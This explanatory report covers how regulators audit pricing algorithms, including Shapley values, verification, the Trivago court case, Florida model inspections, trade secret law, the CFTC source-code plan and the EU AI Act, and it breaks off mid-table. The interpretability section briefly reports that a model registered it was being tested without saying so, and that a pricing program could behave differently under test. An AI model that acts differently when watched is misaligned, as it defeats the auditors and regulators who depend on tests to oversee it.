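Two invented programs set a price using only each seller's last price, which was either low or high. The "adding" program charges $10 plus $3 for each high price. The "all-or-nothing" program charges $16 if both prices were high and $10 otherwise. When both were high, both programs charge $16, and each input gets a Shapley value of $3. In the all-or-nothing program, this is the average of $0 for the first input to switch from low to high and $6 for the second. The Shapley values are the same even though the programs respond differently if the rival now cuts its price. The adding program responds moderately, charging $13, while the all-or-nothing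 program responds harshly, charging $10.

With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so software often evaluates only a sample of them. The values also depend on the baseline someone chooses. Experts studying the same algorithm can disagree about how much an input matters, as they did in the Trivago case.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that feature attribution, the family of methods that includes Shapley values, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The title refers to a similar failure in brain imaging, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and, using the standard analysis of the time, found brain activity that seemed to respond. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it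 against explicit alternatives. A pricing auditor could begin by running the same tool on the seller's network and on an untrained copy. If the two explanations look much the same, they are not evidence of what the seller's network learned.

### Proving one property

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input within stated limits. For example, an auditor might want to prove that if a rival cuts its price by up to 10% and nothing else changes, the network's price drops by no more than 5%.

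The small network's design makes an exact check of the property possible in principle. Each of its 128 hidden units passes on either its total or zero. For any given combination of these outcomes, the scores are ordinary weighted sums of the inputs, and a computer can check the property exactly. There could be as many as 2 to the power of 128 combinations, far too many to go through, but the software can rule out most of them by calculating limits on the units' totals. Suppose a unit's total is 2x − 3y + 1, where x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 0.2. The total can never be lower than 0.4, so the unit always passes it on, and the software can skip every combination in which that unit passes on zero. Because the property compares prices before and after a cut, the software has to follow two copies of the network at once.

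The search can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time available. A counterexample may be the most useful to an authority, because it is a specific situation in which the program retaliates, and anyone with the weights can reproduce it. A proof applies only to the weights the auditor checked, so if the network is retrained every night, each proof is valid for at most a day.

Choosing which property to check is harder than checking it. A network could satisfy this property and still punish a rival's price cut three days later, when the cut appears among the past prices. A shop that innocently matches its rivals' prices would fail the check. With a language model, the property is hard even to state, because the rival's price cut appears somewhere in a page of text. A model with billions of weights is also far too large to check exhaustively in this way.

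### Interpretability research in December 2026

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. For years their most ambitious goal was a complete account of how a network produces its behaviour, which is roughly what an auditor would need to read a pricing network like ordinary code. The leading groups have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

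*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to focus on breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, auditors will learn less about newer pricing agents from notes like those that Fish and colleagues found informative.

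In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons (units) in models with up to trillions of weights. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and blames earlier failures on weak tools and ordinary flaws in network design. Even if the hypothesis is right, an auditor who knows that a certain unit responds to a rival's discount still doesn't know what price the network will set once thousands of other units have had their effect, or what the rival's program will do next.

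A different approach is to translate a model's internal state into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe the internal numbers in English and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description. The more accurately the second copy rebuilds them, the more information the description must have carried. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal state registered that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. A pricing program that can recognise a test could charge different prices during one.

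The method needs the model's internal state, which a seller cannot provide if someone else's model sets its prices. The method's descriptions may also be false, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward honest or readable explanations. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. For now, even an auditor with full access to a network's weights cannot rule out hidden behaviour.

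## Investigations that read the code, and what they cost

Australian court records give an unusually full account of an authority reading a company's code. In August 2018 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago, a hotel comparison site whose advertisements had promised users the best price. Trivago does not set room prices but receives offers from booking sites such as Expedia. For each hotel, its program picks one offer to display in large green type. Three others appear next to it in smaller type, and users have to click a button to see the rest.

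Booking sites pay Trivago a fee for each click on their offers, and they choose how much to bid. The ACCC suspected that Trivago chose which offer to highlight based more on these bids than on room prices.

The ACCC used its legal powers to demand the source code and records of the program's inputs and outputs. According to the OECD, the ACCC's data scientists drafted the demands, read the code line by line and calculated some simple statistics. This took a lot of staff time, but it convinced them, before the ACCC went to court, that there was a case. They later helped choose the questions for the expert witnesses and interpret the answers. Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC, said that its data unit had "played a pivotal role", as reported in First 5000's *The data economy will drive dynamic change*.

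### Nine questions for two experts

In the Federal Court of Australia case *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), each side hired a computer science expert. The ACCC chose Victor Bajanov of the analytics firm Quantium, and Trivago chose David Parkes, a Harvard professor. In his judgment, Justice Moshinsky goes through the nine questions they answered. Some were broad, such as how the program works and how much each input matters. Others required a count, such as how often the program highlights an offer when a cheaper one exists.

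The experts wrote two reports each between May and August 2019. Their joint report is dated 9 September, the first day of a five-day trial. They then gave evidence side by side, in closed court because parts of the algorithm were commercially sensitive.

They agreed on how the program worked. It scores every offer and highlights the highest-scoring one. The score depends on a dozen figures, including the room price, the booking site's fee and a "priority modifier" that the program multiplies by the fee. Parkes described the modifier as a kind of quality adjustment. Other inputs describe the hotel, such as its average past price, or the competing offers, such as the lowest price in the listing. The program also removes any offer whose fee or expected revenue is below a minimum, no matter how cheap the room is.

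They disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Bajanov had the code but at first lacked some of the coefficients, the numbers that set how much each input counts. He estimated them from Trivago's records for four cities on three dates between December 2017 and April 2018. In his estimates, the room price had the largest effect on an offer's score, followed by the fee. The price also ranked first under Trivago's actual coefficients, at least for the two earlier dates.

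However, a booking site benefits from a good score only if it is the best one. Bajanov compared this to a sprint, where age may explain much of the variation in a group's running times but is less useful for predicting the winner, because most of the group never had a chance. He therefore trained a second model to predict from the records which offer the program would highlight. In this model, the fee was by far the most important input and the room price hardly mattered.

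Parkes called this use of the model "critically flawed". He took Trivago's actual scoring formula, changed the inputs and observed whether a different offer ranked first. The table gives the importance each expert assigned to the three main inputs across the three dates.

| Input | Bajanov: predicting the actual winners | Parkes: changing the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Booking site's fee | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
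| Room price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

An invented example shows how both rankings can be right. Suppose the formula is:

score = 300 − price + 4 × fee

Four booking sites offer the same room:

| Booking site | Price | Fee | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $1.00 | 104 |
| B | $200 | $1.50 | 106 |
| C | $201 | $2.00 | 107 |
| D | $230 | $2.00 | 78 |

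Site C wins, although it charges a dollar more than A or B. The three sites with a realistic chance rank in order of their fees, so a model trained on many such listings would learn to predict the winner from the fee. But C would lose its place if it raised its price by just over a dollar, or about half a per cent, while its fee would have to fall by more than an eighth to have the same effect.

Parkes made the same point with apartments in his neighbourhood. Rents there are similar, because nobody visits an overpriced apartment. Someone who studied only which apartments found tenants might conclude that natural light matters more than rent. Parkes argued that Trivago's program likewise pushes booking sites towards similar prices, and the fee then breaks the tie.

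Justice Moshinsky held that the two methods addressed different questions and that both answers could be useful, and he did not choose between them. He noted that the fee was a very significant factor even on Parkes's figures. He also doubted whether "tiebreaker" was the right word when the highlighted offer cost considerably more than the cheapest one.

Closer reading of the code would not have resolved this part of the dispute, because the two experts disagreed about what it means for an input to be important. Neither accused the other of carrying out his method incorrectly, and by the end both had seen results based on the true coefficients.

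### The count that both experts accepted

The experts did agree that the highlighted offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. The size of the difference varied:

| Highlighted offer compared with the cheapest | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Same price | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% dearer | 29.9% |
| 1% to 5% dearer | 16.2% |
| 5% to 10% dearer | 9.4% |
| More than 10% dearer | 11.3% |

In nearly half of the listings where Trivago highlighted a more expensive offer, the price difference was therefore 1% or less, which is at most A$2 on a room costing A$200. The count also includes cheap offers that the program had removed from the site. Including them is reasonable for testing a promise to find the best price, but it overstates how often users could have found a cheaper offer on the page.

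The fee explained most of the choices of a more expensive offer. When the highlighted offer was not the cheapest, its fee was higher than the cheapest offer's in 95.9% of cases. Parkes accepted this and told the court that nobody needed "all of the fancy analysis" to understand it. If two prices are close and only price and fee matter much, the fee will usually determine which offer is highlighted.

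In January 2020 Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia found that Trivago had misled consumers. Over nearly three years, users had clicked about 57 million times on highlighted offers that were not the cheapest. Three judges of the same court dismissed Trivago's appeal in November 2020, in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). Trivago argued for a penalty of no more than A$15 million and the ACCC for at least A$90 million. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), Justice Moshinsky set it at A$44.7 million and ordered Trivago to pay the ACCC's legal costs. He made that decision on 22 April 2022, more than three and a half years after the ACCC had sued.

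### What the code added to the data

Counting how often a highlighted offer is the cheapest requires only a list of offers with their prices and a record of which one the program chose, not the source code. When the appeal failed, the ACCC itself attributed the 66.8% figure to "Trivago's own data".

Other evidence also came from outside the code. In a written answer to the ACCC, Trivago disclosed that users had clicked on a highlighted offer in about 20 million visits over 13 months, but had opened the list of further deals in only 4.7 million. Justice Moshinsky accepted that this supported the ACCC's argument about the highlighted offer's prominence. Trivago had also told booking sites that a higher bid made a prominent position more likely, so the fee's role was known outside the company.

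The code was most useful for testing Trivago's defence. The ACCC alleged that highlighting an offer implied that it was the cheapest or more attractive in some other way. Parkes searched the site on three days in July and August 2019 and found 85 listings in which the highlighted offer was at least 1% more expensive than the cheapest one on display. He compared the two offers on features such as free breakfast, free cancellation and bed size. The offers differed in 87% of cases, and the statistically significant differences favoured the highlighted offer.

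An outside observer could not have ruled out that the program was choosing better deals. Both experts knew that it was not doing so directly, because the score did not include extras such as free breakfast. Parkes suggested that it might do so indirectly, because a booking site with a more attractive offer turns more clicks into bookings and can afford a higher fee. Justice Moshinsky was not persuaded, because neither expert had seen how booking sites decide what to bid. Parkes had also not put a value on the extras, so nobody could tell whether a free breakfast was worth the higher price.

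The code also showed that a filter removed some offers from Trivago's website. Someone who collected prices from the site's pages would never have seen these offers. Trivago's records included them but didn't mark which offers users had been shown, so without knowing about the filter, the experts could easily have misread their own count.

Access to the program helped the defence as well. Parkes could test what would happen at other prices and fees because he had the formula and its coefficients. Past records alone would have allowed only Bajanov's approach, which produced a worse result for Trivago.

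Even so, neither expert could analyse how Trivago calculated the "landing page score", on which the priority modifier depended heavily. Trivago had described the score as a measure of how good a booking site's web page was for users, but it called none of its employees as witnesses. Justice Moshinsky therefore refused to accept that the score worked as Trivago had described. An authority that asks for one program's code may likewise find that an important input comes from another program.

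The ACCC could probably have proved from the data alone that Trivago's claims were wrong. The code helped the ACCC decide whether to sue, and made the result harder for Trivago to explain away. High prices alone do not prove collusion, so in a collusion case an authority would depend more on access to the programs.

Other authorities have relied on different combinations of evidence. The OECD describes how Italy's competition authority examined the way Amazon scored sellers for the "Buy Box", the offer a shopper gets by default. The score was apparently a weighted sum of five variables, a simple formula to read. In its case against Google's shopping service, the European Commission listed internal documents, experiments, traffic data and the results of around 1.7 billion searches, but not source code.

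### Regular inspections in Florida

The ACCC read Trivago's code once, for a lawsuit, but Florida has inspected software regularly since the 1990s. Insurers there use computer models to estimate how much damage hurricanes will do, and these estimates help determine what homeowners pay. In 1995 the state legislature created a commission of experts to decide which models are reliable. An insurer that asks the state to approve its rates has to use methods or models that the commission has accepted, and may not adjust them.

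The commission sends a "Professional Team" to inspect each model at the company that built it. According to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), the team has 11 members, who cover meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial work and computing. Two of them are computing specialists. A review goes through several steps:

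1. The company submits a detailed description of its model and a set of completed forms.
2. State officials give at least two months' notice of the visit, and the team sends a letter with specific questions.
3. The company provides electronic files two working days before the visit.
4. On site, the team examines data and code, questions the people responsible for each component and checks the model against published standards.
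5. The company runs the model live under the team's supervision.
6. Before leaving, team members confirm that they have deleted all trade secret material from their computers.

A company might adjust its model to produce attractive results for the forms and then sell insurers a different version. Reading the code cannot address this problem, but watching the model run live lets the team compare its results with those the company submitted.

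One such visit took place from 22 to 25 April 2025 at Impact Forecasting, part of the insurance broker Aon. The commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) lists five reviewers, including a computer scientist, and 19 people from the company. If everyone attended throughout, the visit took 20 working days of the reviewers' time and 76 of the company's, excluding preparation. The company had first submitted its documents more than five months earlier, in November 2024. According to another *Professional Team Report* (2025), the team spent three days on a model at Florida International University a month after the Aon visit.

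At Impact Forecasting, the team concentrated on changes to the model. The company had added recent storms and recalibrated its damage estimates with new insurance claims, which together raised projected losses across the state by 20.1%. The team asked why changes to the storm component alone had moved projected losses by as much as 30% in several counties. They also examined the company's version control system and compared the model's results with past claims. They found no sign that the company had deliberately adjusted one component to make up for errors in another.

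The cost to the state has been modest. In its first twelve years the commission held 128 meetings and 52 on-site reviews, and spent a little over $4 million in total. The reviews therefore cost at most about $80,000 each on average, at the prices of the time. The companies also have their own costs, which appear to be larger, judging by the staff numbers at Impact Forecasting.

Several features keep the work manageable. A company needs the commission's approval before insurers can rely on its model, so it has good reason to have its documents and staff ready. Returning companies mostly have to explain their changes, although the team also checks selected unchanged parts. The commission also had few models to inspect, reviewing only eight in those first twelve years.

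There are far more online sellers, and no authority could visit them all. It might be able to visit the companies that supply pricing software, since one supplier can serve many sellers. The OECD considers competitors' use of the same supplier the most serious threat of algorithmic collusion, so these companies would be a sensible place to start.

Florida's approach also depends on the model staying the same. Acceptance under the 2025 standards lasts until November 2029. If a difference of more than 1% in projected losses comes to light before then, even in a single postal area, the commission suspends its acceptance, and the company has 60 days to fix the problem.

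A seller could keep a simple repricing rule unchanged for four years, or report each revision, but a neural network that retrains every night would break a 1% limit almost immediately. An inspector could instead approve the training procedure and the limits on the network's prices, but would no longer be approving the prices.

### Who would do the reading

Most competition authorities have few people who could repeat what the ACCC's data scientists did. The OECD reports that 11 of 35 authorities in one survey had a data unit by the end of 2019, and that 19 of 32 in a second survey had one in 2022. The second survey also included a question about the share of competition staff, excluding administrators, who were data scientists.

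| Share who were data scientists | Authorities with a data unit in 2022 |
|---|---|
| 12% | Poland |
| 5–6% | Austria, European Commission, Greece, Mexico, Romania, United Kingdom |
| 3–4% | Chile, Netherlands, South Korea, Spain |
| 1–2% | Colombia, France |
| 0% | Brazil, New Zealand, Switzerland |
| No figure | Australia, Canada, Germany |

An authority can evidently have a data unit without having any data scientists. Austria's figure counts specialists in computer forensics, who recover evidence from seized devices and may never have analysed an algorithm. The data scientists also work on mergers and market studies, so they can spend only some of their time reading code.

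The OECD gives less detailed figures in a later report, *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights*. Around 40% of its members' authorities had a specialised data unit in 2023, and at least half had appointed a chief data officer. The 2022 survey covered a different group, which included non-members such as Brazil and Romania, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that authorities have been closing their data units.

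According to the same report, authorities averaged 145 competition staff in 2022–24, up from 123 in 2015–17. If 4% of them were data scientists, the average authority would have about six. Six people could handle a case like Trivago's, perhaps with an outside expert, but could not regularly inspect the software of every large retailer.

Florida has had trouble filling posts as well. In November 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including the one for an expert in computer systems design. The inspection team still had its two computing specialists.

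Governments can share scarce staff. Singapore has a central group of data scientists and software engineers who support departments across the government, and the OECD suggests that other countries could pool expertise similarly. Authorities can also hire private auditing firms.

Investigators can also save money by reading less code. The OECD describes authorities that begin by finding out what a program is for, who built it and what problems turned up in testing. Asking an engineer which file calculates the price may save an investigator a week of searching. Neither expert in the Trivago case could examine the landing page score, which suggests asking early about every input that comes from another system.

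Reading the code of some programs may not be worth the money. The OECD warns that manual code review can be slow and expensive and still not prove harm, and it recommends matching the effort to the harm under investigation. A penalty of A$44.7 million can justify months of expert work that would be excessive for a complaint about a small shop's repricing rule.

### What AI can make cheaper

AI has changed line-by-line reading more than any other part of this work. By late 2026, AI agents write and revise large programs themselves, which requires them to work out what unfamiliar code does. An investigator can ask an agent to find every place where a booking site's fee affects an offer's score, then check the lines it lists. Neither the ACCC's data scientists nor the two experts in the Trivago case had such help.

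The share of time an authority saves by using AI to read code depends on how much of the work is reading. Suppose a lawsuit takes 1,000 hours of expert time, of which 200 go on reading code, 300 on analysing data and 500 on reports and court appearances. If AI cuts the reading time by 90%, the total falls by 180 hours, or 18%. For a routine inspection that takes 250 hours, 200 of them spent reading, the same cut would reduce the total by 72%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that AI will save a larger share of the time in routine inspections than in lawsuits.

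In the Trivago case, much of the effort went into problems that faster reading would not have solved. Bajanov had to estimate coefficients because he had not yet received them. The experts could not analyse the landing page score because they lacked the information. They mainly disagreed about which of two sound calculations answered the court's question. An AI system could have run both calculations in an afternoon, but someone would still have had to choose between them or explain, as Justice Moshinsky did, why no choice was necessary.

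Checking takes time too. The joint report marked several of Parkes's figures as not verified by Bajanov. If AI produces more analyses, experts will have more to verify before they can agree. AI can also help with the checking, for example by writing a second program that recalculates a figure independently, but each side still needs a person willing to vouch for the result.

Australian courts expect experts to explain how their specialised knowledge led to their opinions. Justice Moshinsky excluded parts of a behavioural economist's report because they lacked this explanation. An expert who simply repeated an AI system's conclusion about a piece of code would probably face the same objection.

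Courts might treat AI assistance the way the judge in this trial treated help from a consulting firm. Parkes's evidence revealed that the firm, Keystone Strategy, had helped him substantially with his reports. Justice Moshinsky said the reports should ideally have described the firm's role, but he accepted them because he was satisfied that Parkes had checked the drafting and calculations and that the opinions were his own. If courts apply the same test to AI, experts will be able to use it freely as long as they disclose it and check the work, though the checking will take up some of the time the software saves.

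Florida is already adapting its inspections to AI. Its 2025 standards add sections on the use of AI in hurricane models and on software engineering with AI, and companies have to show inspectors their policies and procedures for the latter. Inspections could take more work when AI writes much of a program, because inspectors rely on the company's engineers to explain the code, and those engineers may know it less well.

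Competition authorities are also using AI themselves. AI and data tools had become the norm among the 25 authorities in a Stanford University survey, according to Global Competition Review's *AI ubiquitous in global antitrust enforcement, report finds* (2025). The tools include software that looks for signs of rigged bids and systems for searching electronic evidence, neither of which involves reading a company's code. Some authorities raised concerns about security and staffing. *Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities* (2026), by a competition expert at the OECD, recommends that an authority's leaders set rules for managing the risks before expanding its use of such tools.

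An authority that sends a seller's source code to an AI company's servers gives another business access to it, so the seller or a court may not allow this, even though it is the cheapest way to read the code. The authority can avoid the problem by running a model on its own computers, but it then needs suitable hardware and people to maintain it.

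## Trade secrets: what can leak, and how the law limits access

After an authority obtains a seller's code, the code could end up on an AI company's server or elsewhere. Even a very simple program can reveal more than the prices it sets. A rival who drops to $10.50 can see the bookseller's program stop at $11.00 and learn the price floor without seeing the code. A rival who has read the code also knows that the floor is cost plus two dollars, and can work out that the bookseller pays $9.00 for the book and ask the wholesaler for the same terms.

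When a pricing program learns, the damage from a leak depends on which file leaks. The formula that updates a Q-learning table is in textbooks, so a competitor would gain little from it. The table, or a network's weights, would let the competitor calculate the seller's response to any price, although a stolen copy loses value as the program keeps learning. The FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, raised a similar concern about trading software, whose code "details how the firm will trade in the future".

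### How code could get out

Government agencies have lost confidential files on a large scale. J. Christopher Giancarlo was a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American markets in futures and other derivatives. His *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) listed several recent incidents. Hackers took 21.5 million personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, which failed a security audit six months after discovering the breach. Hackers also broke into the networks of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. At another bank regulator, an employee copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives before retiring and later could not find the drives.

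Giancarlo chose the examples to argue against a plan to collect source code, but none of them, by Giancarlo's account, involved source code. Another item on the list, which crashed the CFTC's own servers, was a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a system but does not copy its files. The incidents do show that an agency can lose files through its own staff as well as through hackers. The law blog Crowell Trade Secrets Trends pointed out in *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) that confidentiality rules and punishments do not improve a network's technical security.

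Outside experts pose a different risk. An authority without enough specialists of its own has to hire them, and people who understand pricing software may also work for the companies that make it. An expert who has studied one seller's method of estimating demand could use the idea in a rival's program without copying any code. The expert might do this unknowingly, and the first seller would have trouble proving it.

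Court cases create a third risk, because judges normally hear evidence in public and give reasons for their decisions. Trivago's experts testified in closed court, but the published judgment still reveals the program's main inputs and how much each mattered.

Freedom-of-information laws let the public request documents that an agency holds. The American law exempts trade secrets, but someone has to decide which documents qualify. The CFTC, for example, tells people who send it exempt information to file a petition for confidential treatment. If a company forgets to file one, or an official disagrees with the company about what is secret, the document could legally become public. A disagreement of this kind, over pesticides, led to the main American ruling on trade secrets that a company has given to the government.

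### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

Companies that want to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it and submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to disclose much of such data to the public. It also allowed the agency to use one company's data when judging a competitor's application, in some cases only after ten years or in return for payment.

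Monsanto sued, arguing that the new rules violated the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A lower court agreed and blocked the rules, but the US Supreme Court reversed most of that decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

The justices first considered whether a trade secret is property. State law usually settles what counts as property, and Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters, recognised trade secrets as such. An owner can also sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and if the owner goes bankrupt, it passes to the bankruptcy trustee. The Court therefore held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets. An owner who reveals the secret to people with no duty to keep it loses the property right.

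Whether disclosure would take this property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. The law had changed twice, so the Court divided the data by submission date.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing either way about health and safety data | No |
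| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for trade secrets that the company had marked | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Disclosure and use by the EPA under published rules | No |

In the period covered by the first row, a criminal statute already punished officials who leaked trade secrets, but the Court held that this was not a promise of secrecy. The statute covered only unauthorised leaks, and pesticides had attracted so much public concern that Monsanto should have realised the government might one day authorise disclosure. In the middle period, by contrast, the government had given an explicit guarantee and companies had relied on it.

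The EPA pointed out that Monsanto could still use its data after disclosure. The Court considered this irrelevant, since the data were valuable as property because competitors did not have them, and disclosure would destroy that advantage.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the EPA from going ahead. The Court found that any taking would serve a public use and that Monsanto could sue the government for compensation afterwards. The lower court had therefore been wrong to block the rules.

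The ruling lets the government require trade secrets from a company that wants a licence, and publish them if the law gave fair warning. If the government has promised secrecy, it may still disclose them, but it must compensate the company. An authority that reads a pricing program in confidence and returns it does less than the EPA proposed, because no competitor receives anything.

Legislators who want auditors' findings published should say so before collecting any code. If they promise complete secrecy and change their minds later, the government may owe compensation to every seller that relied on the promise.

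The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the Court stressed that Monsanto had submitted its data voluntarily, in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. Florida's hurricane modellers make a similar bargain, since insurers can rely only on models that the state has accepted. A bookseller doesn't need a permit to set prices and gets nothing in return for its code. It might also object that the demand is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, an issue the Court did not consider in *Monsanto*. A few decades later, that objection helped to defeat the most ambitious American plan for inspecting source code.

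### The plan to open traders' code

Automated trading contributed to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the prices of many American shares and stock index futures plunged and recovered extremely quickly. Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a coding error. The CFTC responded in December 2015 by proposing Regulation Automated Trading, which mostly concerned limits and checks on automated orders.

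One provision would have required trading firms to keep a "source code repository", with a record of who had changed the code, when and why, and to store it under the CFTC's general record-keeping rule. Thaya Brook Knight (2016) explained in an opinion piece that American financial regulators have long been able to examine a firm's "books and records" without a warrant or subpoena, and that the proposal would have put source code in the same category as a ledger.

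The CFTC received 54 comment letters on the proposal as a whole, and its revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), summarises their comments on source code. The campaign group Better Markets called the provision the most important in the rule, because regulators would otherwise face "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone". Some industry groups accepted that firms should preserve their code and objected mainly to the government's terms of access.

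Many firms wanted the CFTC to need a subpoena to obtain their source code, and worried that hackers would attack any government server that held it. Others doubted that officials could understand the code, or that it could explain an unusual trade without that day's logs. Firms that used licensed software pointed out that they had never seen its source code and could not hand it over. One commenter asked whether Microsoft would have to disclose Excel's source code if a trader built an algorithm in a spreadsheet. The FIA (2016) reported that members of both parties expressed concern at a House of Representatives hearing in July 2016.

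The CFTC replied that it had never intended to collect everyone's code routinely, and in November 2016 it proposed a narrower version:

- About 120 firms would have to comply, although some commenters had expected the first version to cover thousands.
- They would keep their code, their records of changes and their activity logs for five years, if they produced such records in the normal course of business.
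- Officials could obtain these records by subpoena or by a "special call", which the commissioners themselves would have to approve.
- "Source code" would include formulas, configuration files and the parameters used in trading, but not the code of a general tool such as Excel.
- A firm that used another company's software would still be responsible for producing its code.

Because the definition includes parameters, it would probably cover a neural network's weights, which makes it a useful precedent for pricing. The request for logs addressed the complaint that code means little by itself.

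The revision did not satisfy Giancarlo, who cast the only dissenting vote in a 2–1 decision, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Pushes Forward with Reg AT, Source Code Provision as Giancarlo Dissents*. His main argument was that the CFTC could already obtain any firm's code with a subpoena. Both a subpoena and a special call required a vote of the commissioners, so the special call would not be faster. But a firm can challenge a subpoena's scope, timing and method before it hands anything over, and could not have done so with a special call. The proposal also did not stop the officials who received the code from passing it to the enforcement division, which would then not need a subpoena.

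This is a strong argument against the special call as the CFTC designed it, but the problem seems fairly easy to fix. The rule could have given firms a right to object and restricted who could see the code. Giancarlo also proposed safeguards such as reading the code at the firm's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and returning it afterwards. The revised rule contained none of them. It relied on existing confidentiality laws, under which officials who disclose trade secrets can lose their jobs and go to prison.

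In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), a CFTC with different members abandoned the proposal by 3 votes to 2 and said it would not pursue rules that made firms divulge source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who voted with the majority, called the provision "likely unconstitutional". No court decided whether he was right, because the rule never became final. Neither dissenter defended the source code provision. One of them, Dan Berkovitz, conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far", but thought the rest worth keeping.

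American derivatives regulators can still read source code when they investigate a particular firm, but they gave up the chance to read it during routine supervision, when no firm is under suspicion. For pricing software, the same restriction would allow an investigation like the Australian one into Trivago, but would rule out regular inspections unless companies had a reason to agree to them. The dispute over licensed software would also return, since many sellers get their pricing programs from a supplier. An authority would do better to demand the code from the supplier than to hold each seller responsible for code it has never seen.

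### Keeping the code in the room

When source code matters in an American lawsuit, the judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. Under the strictest orders, which resemble Giancarlo's suggestions, the owner puts the code on a computer with no network connection in a locked room, often at its lawyers' office. Reviewers may read the code and take notes, but may not bring in phones or storage devices. They can ask for printed extracts up to a set number of pages, and the owner tracks each copy. Only outside lawyers and named experts may enter, and the owner can object to an expert who works for a competitor.

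An order can also restrict the experts' later work, for example by barring them from helping a competitor develop similar software for a year or two. This is the only safeguard on this list that deals with what an expert remembers, but it is a heavy burden in a field with few experts. Suppose authorities bring five cases a year, hire two experts for each and bar them from industry work for two years. At any time, 20 specialists will be unable to take jobs that probably pay better than the authority does, and some of the best will decline to take part.

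These rules suit programs that people wrote line by line. For a price-matching rule, an extract of a few pages is enough, and a judge can check an expert's account of it. At 500 numbers a page, the small pricing network's 6,479 weights would fit on 13 pages, but nobody could learn much by reading them. A model with a billion weights would fill two million pages. An expert has to run either network to examine it, so the isolated computer needs enough computing power, the software around the network and realistic market data. An order that permits only reading would protect the secret but make the inspection nearly useless. Any AI tools the experts use have to run on the same isolated computer.

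Florida's inspectors use a lighter safeguard, deleting all trade secret material from their computers before they leave the company. Deletion leaves hackers less to steal than a central government repository would, but it also prevents anyone from returning to the files if the findings are later questioned. As a compromise, the company could keep a sealed copy of exactly what the inspectors saw, and cryptographic methods can prove that the copy has not changed.

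### Source code as a last resort in Europe

The European Union's AI Act gives authorities a power to read source code that does not depend on a lawsuit, but surrounds it with conditions. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that the Act lists because they could do serious harm to people's safety or rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, which reproduces the text as of July 2026, national supervisors are entitled to full access to a system's documentation and to the data its developer used for training and testing, where they need these for their work. They can demand source code only if two further conditions hold:

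- They need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- They have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

The supervisor also has to give reasons for the request. Suppose an insurance supervisor suspects that a health insurer's program overcharges some applicants. It would first read the documentation and examine the training data, then test the program on invented applicants who differ in only one respect. If the tests showed a price difference that the documents could not explain, the supervisor could ask for the code. This order makes sense for reasons of cost as well as secrecy, since in the Trivago case the authority proved most of what it needed to by simply counting highlighted offers.

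Article 74 lists documentation, data sets and source code, but not weights, which matter most in a neural network. The CFTC's broader definition would have dealt with this better. Supervisors may be able to argue that weights are part of the documentation or the code, but a developer could argue the opposite.

The power covers very little pricing. Statewatch's *Annex I* gives the wording of the relevant entry in the Act's list, which covers AI for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. Programs that set the prices of hotel rooms, petrol or books are not on the list. Even within insurance, the boundary takes some care to find. The European Commission's *Essential Services* offers examples:

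| Insurance program | High-risk? |
|---|---|
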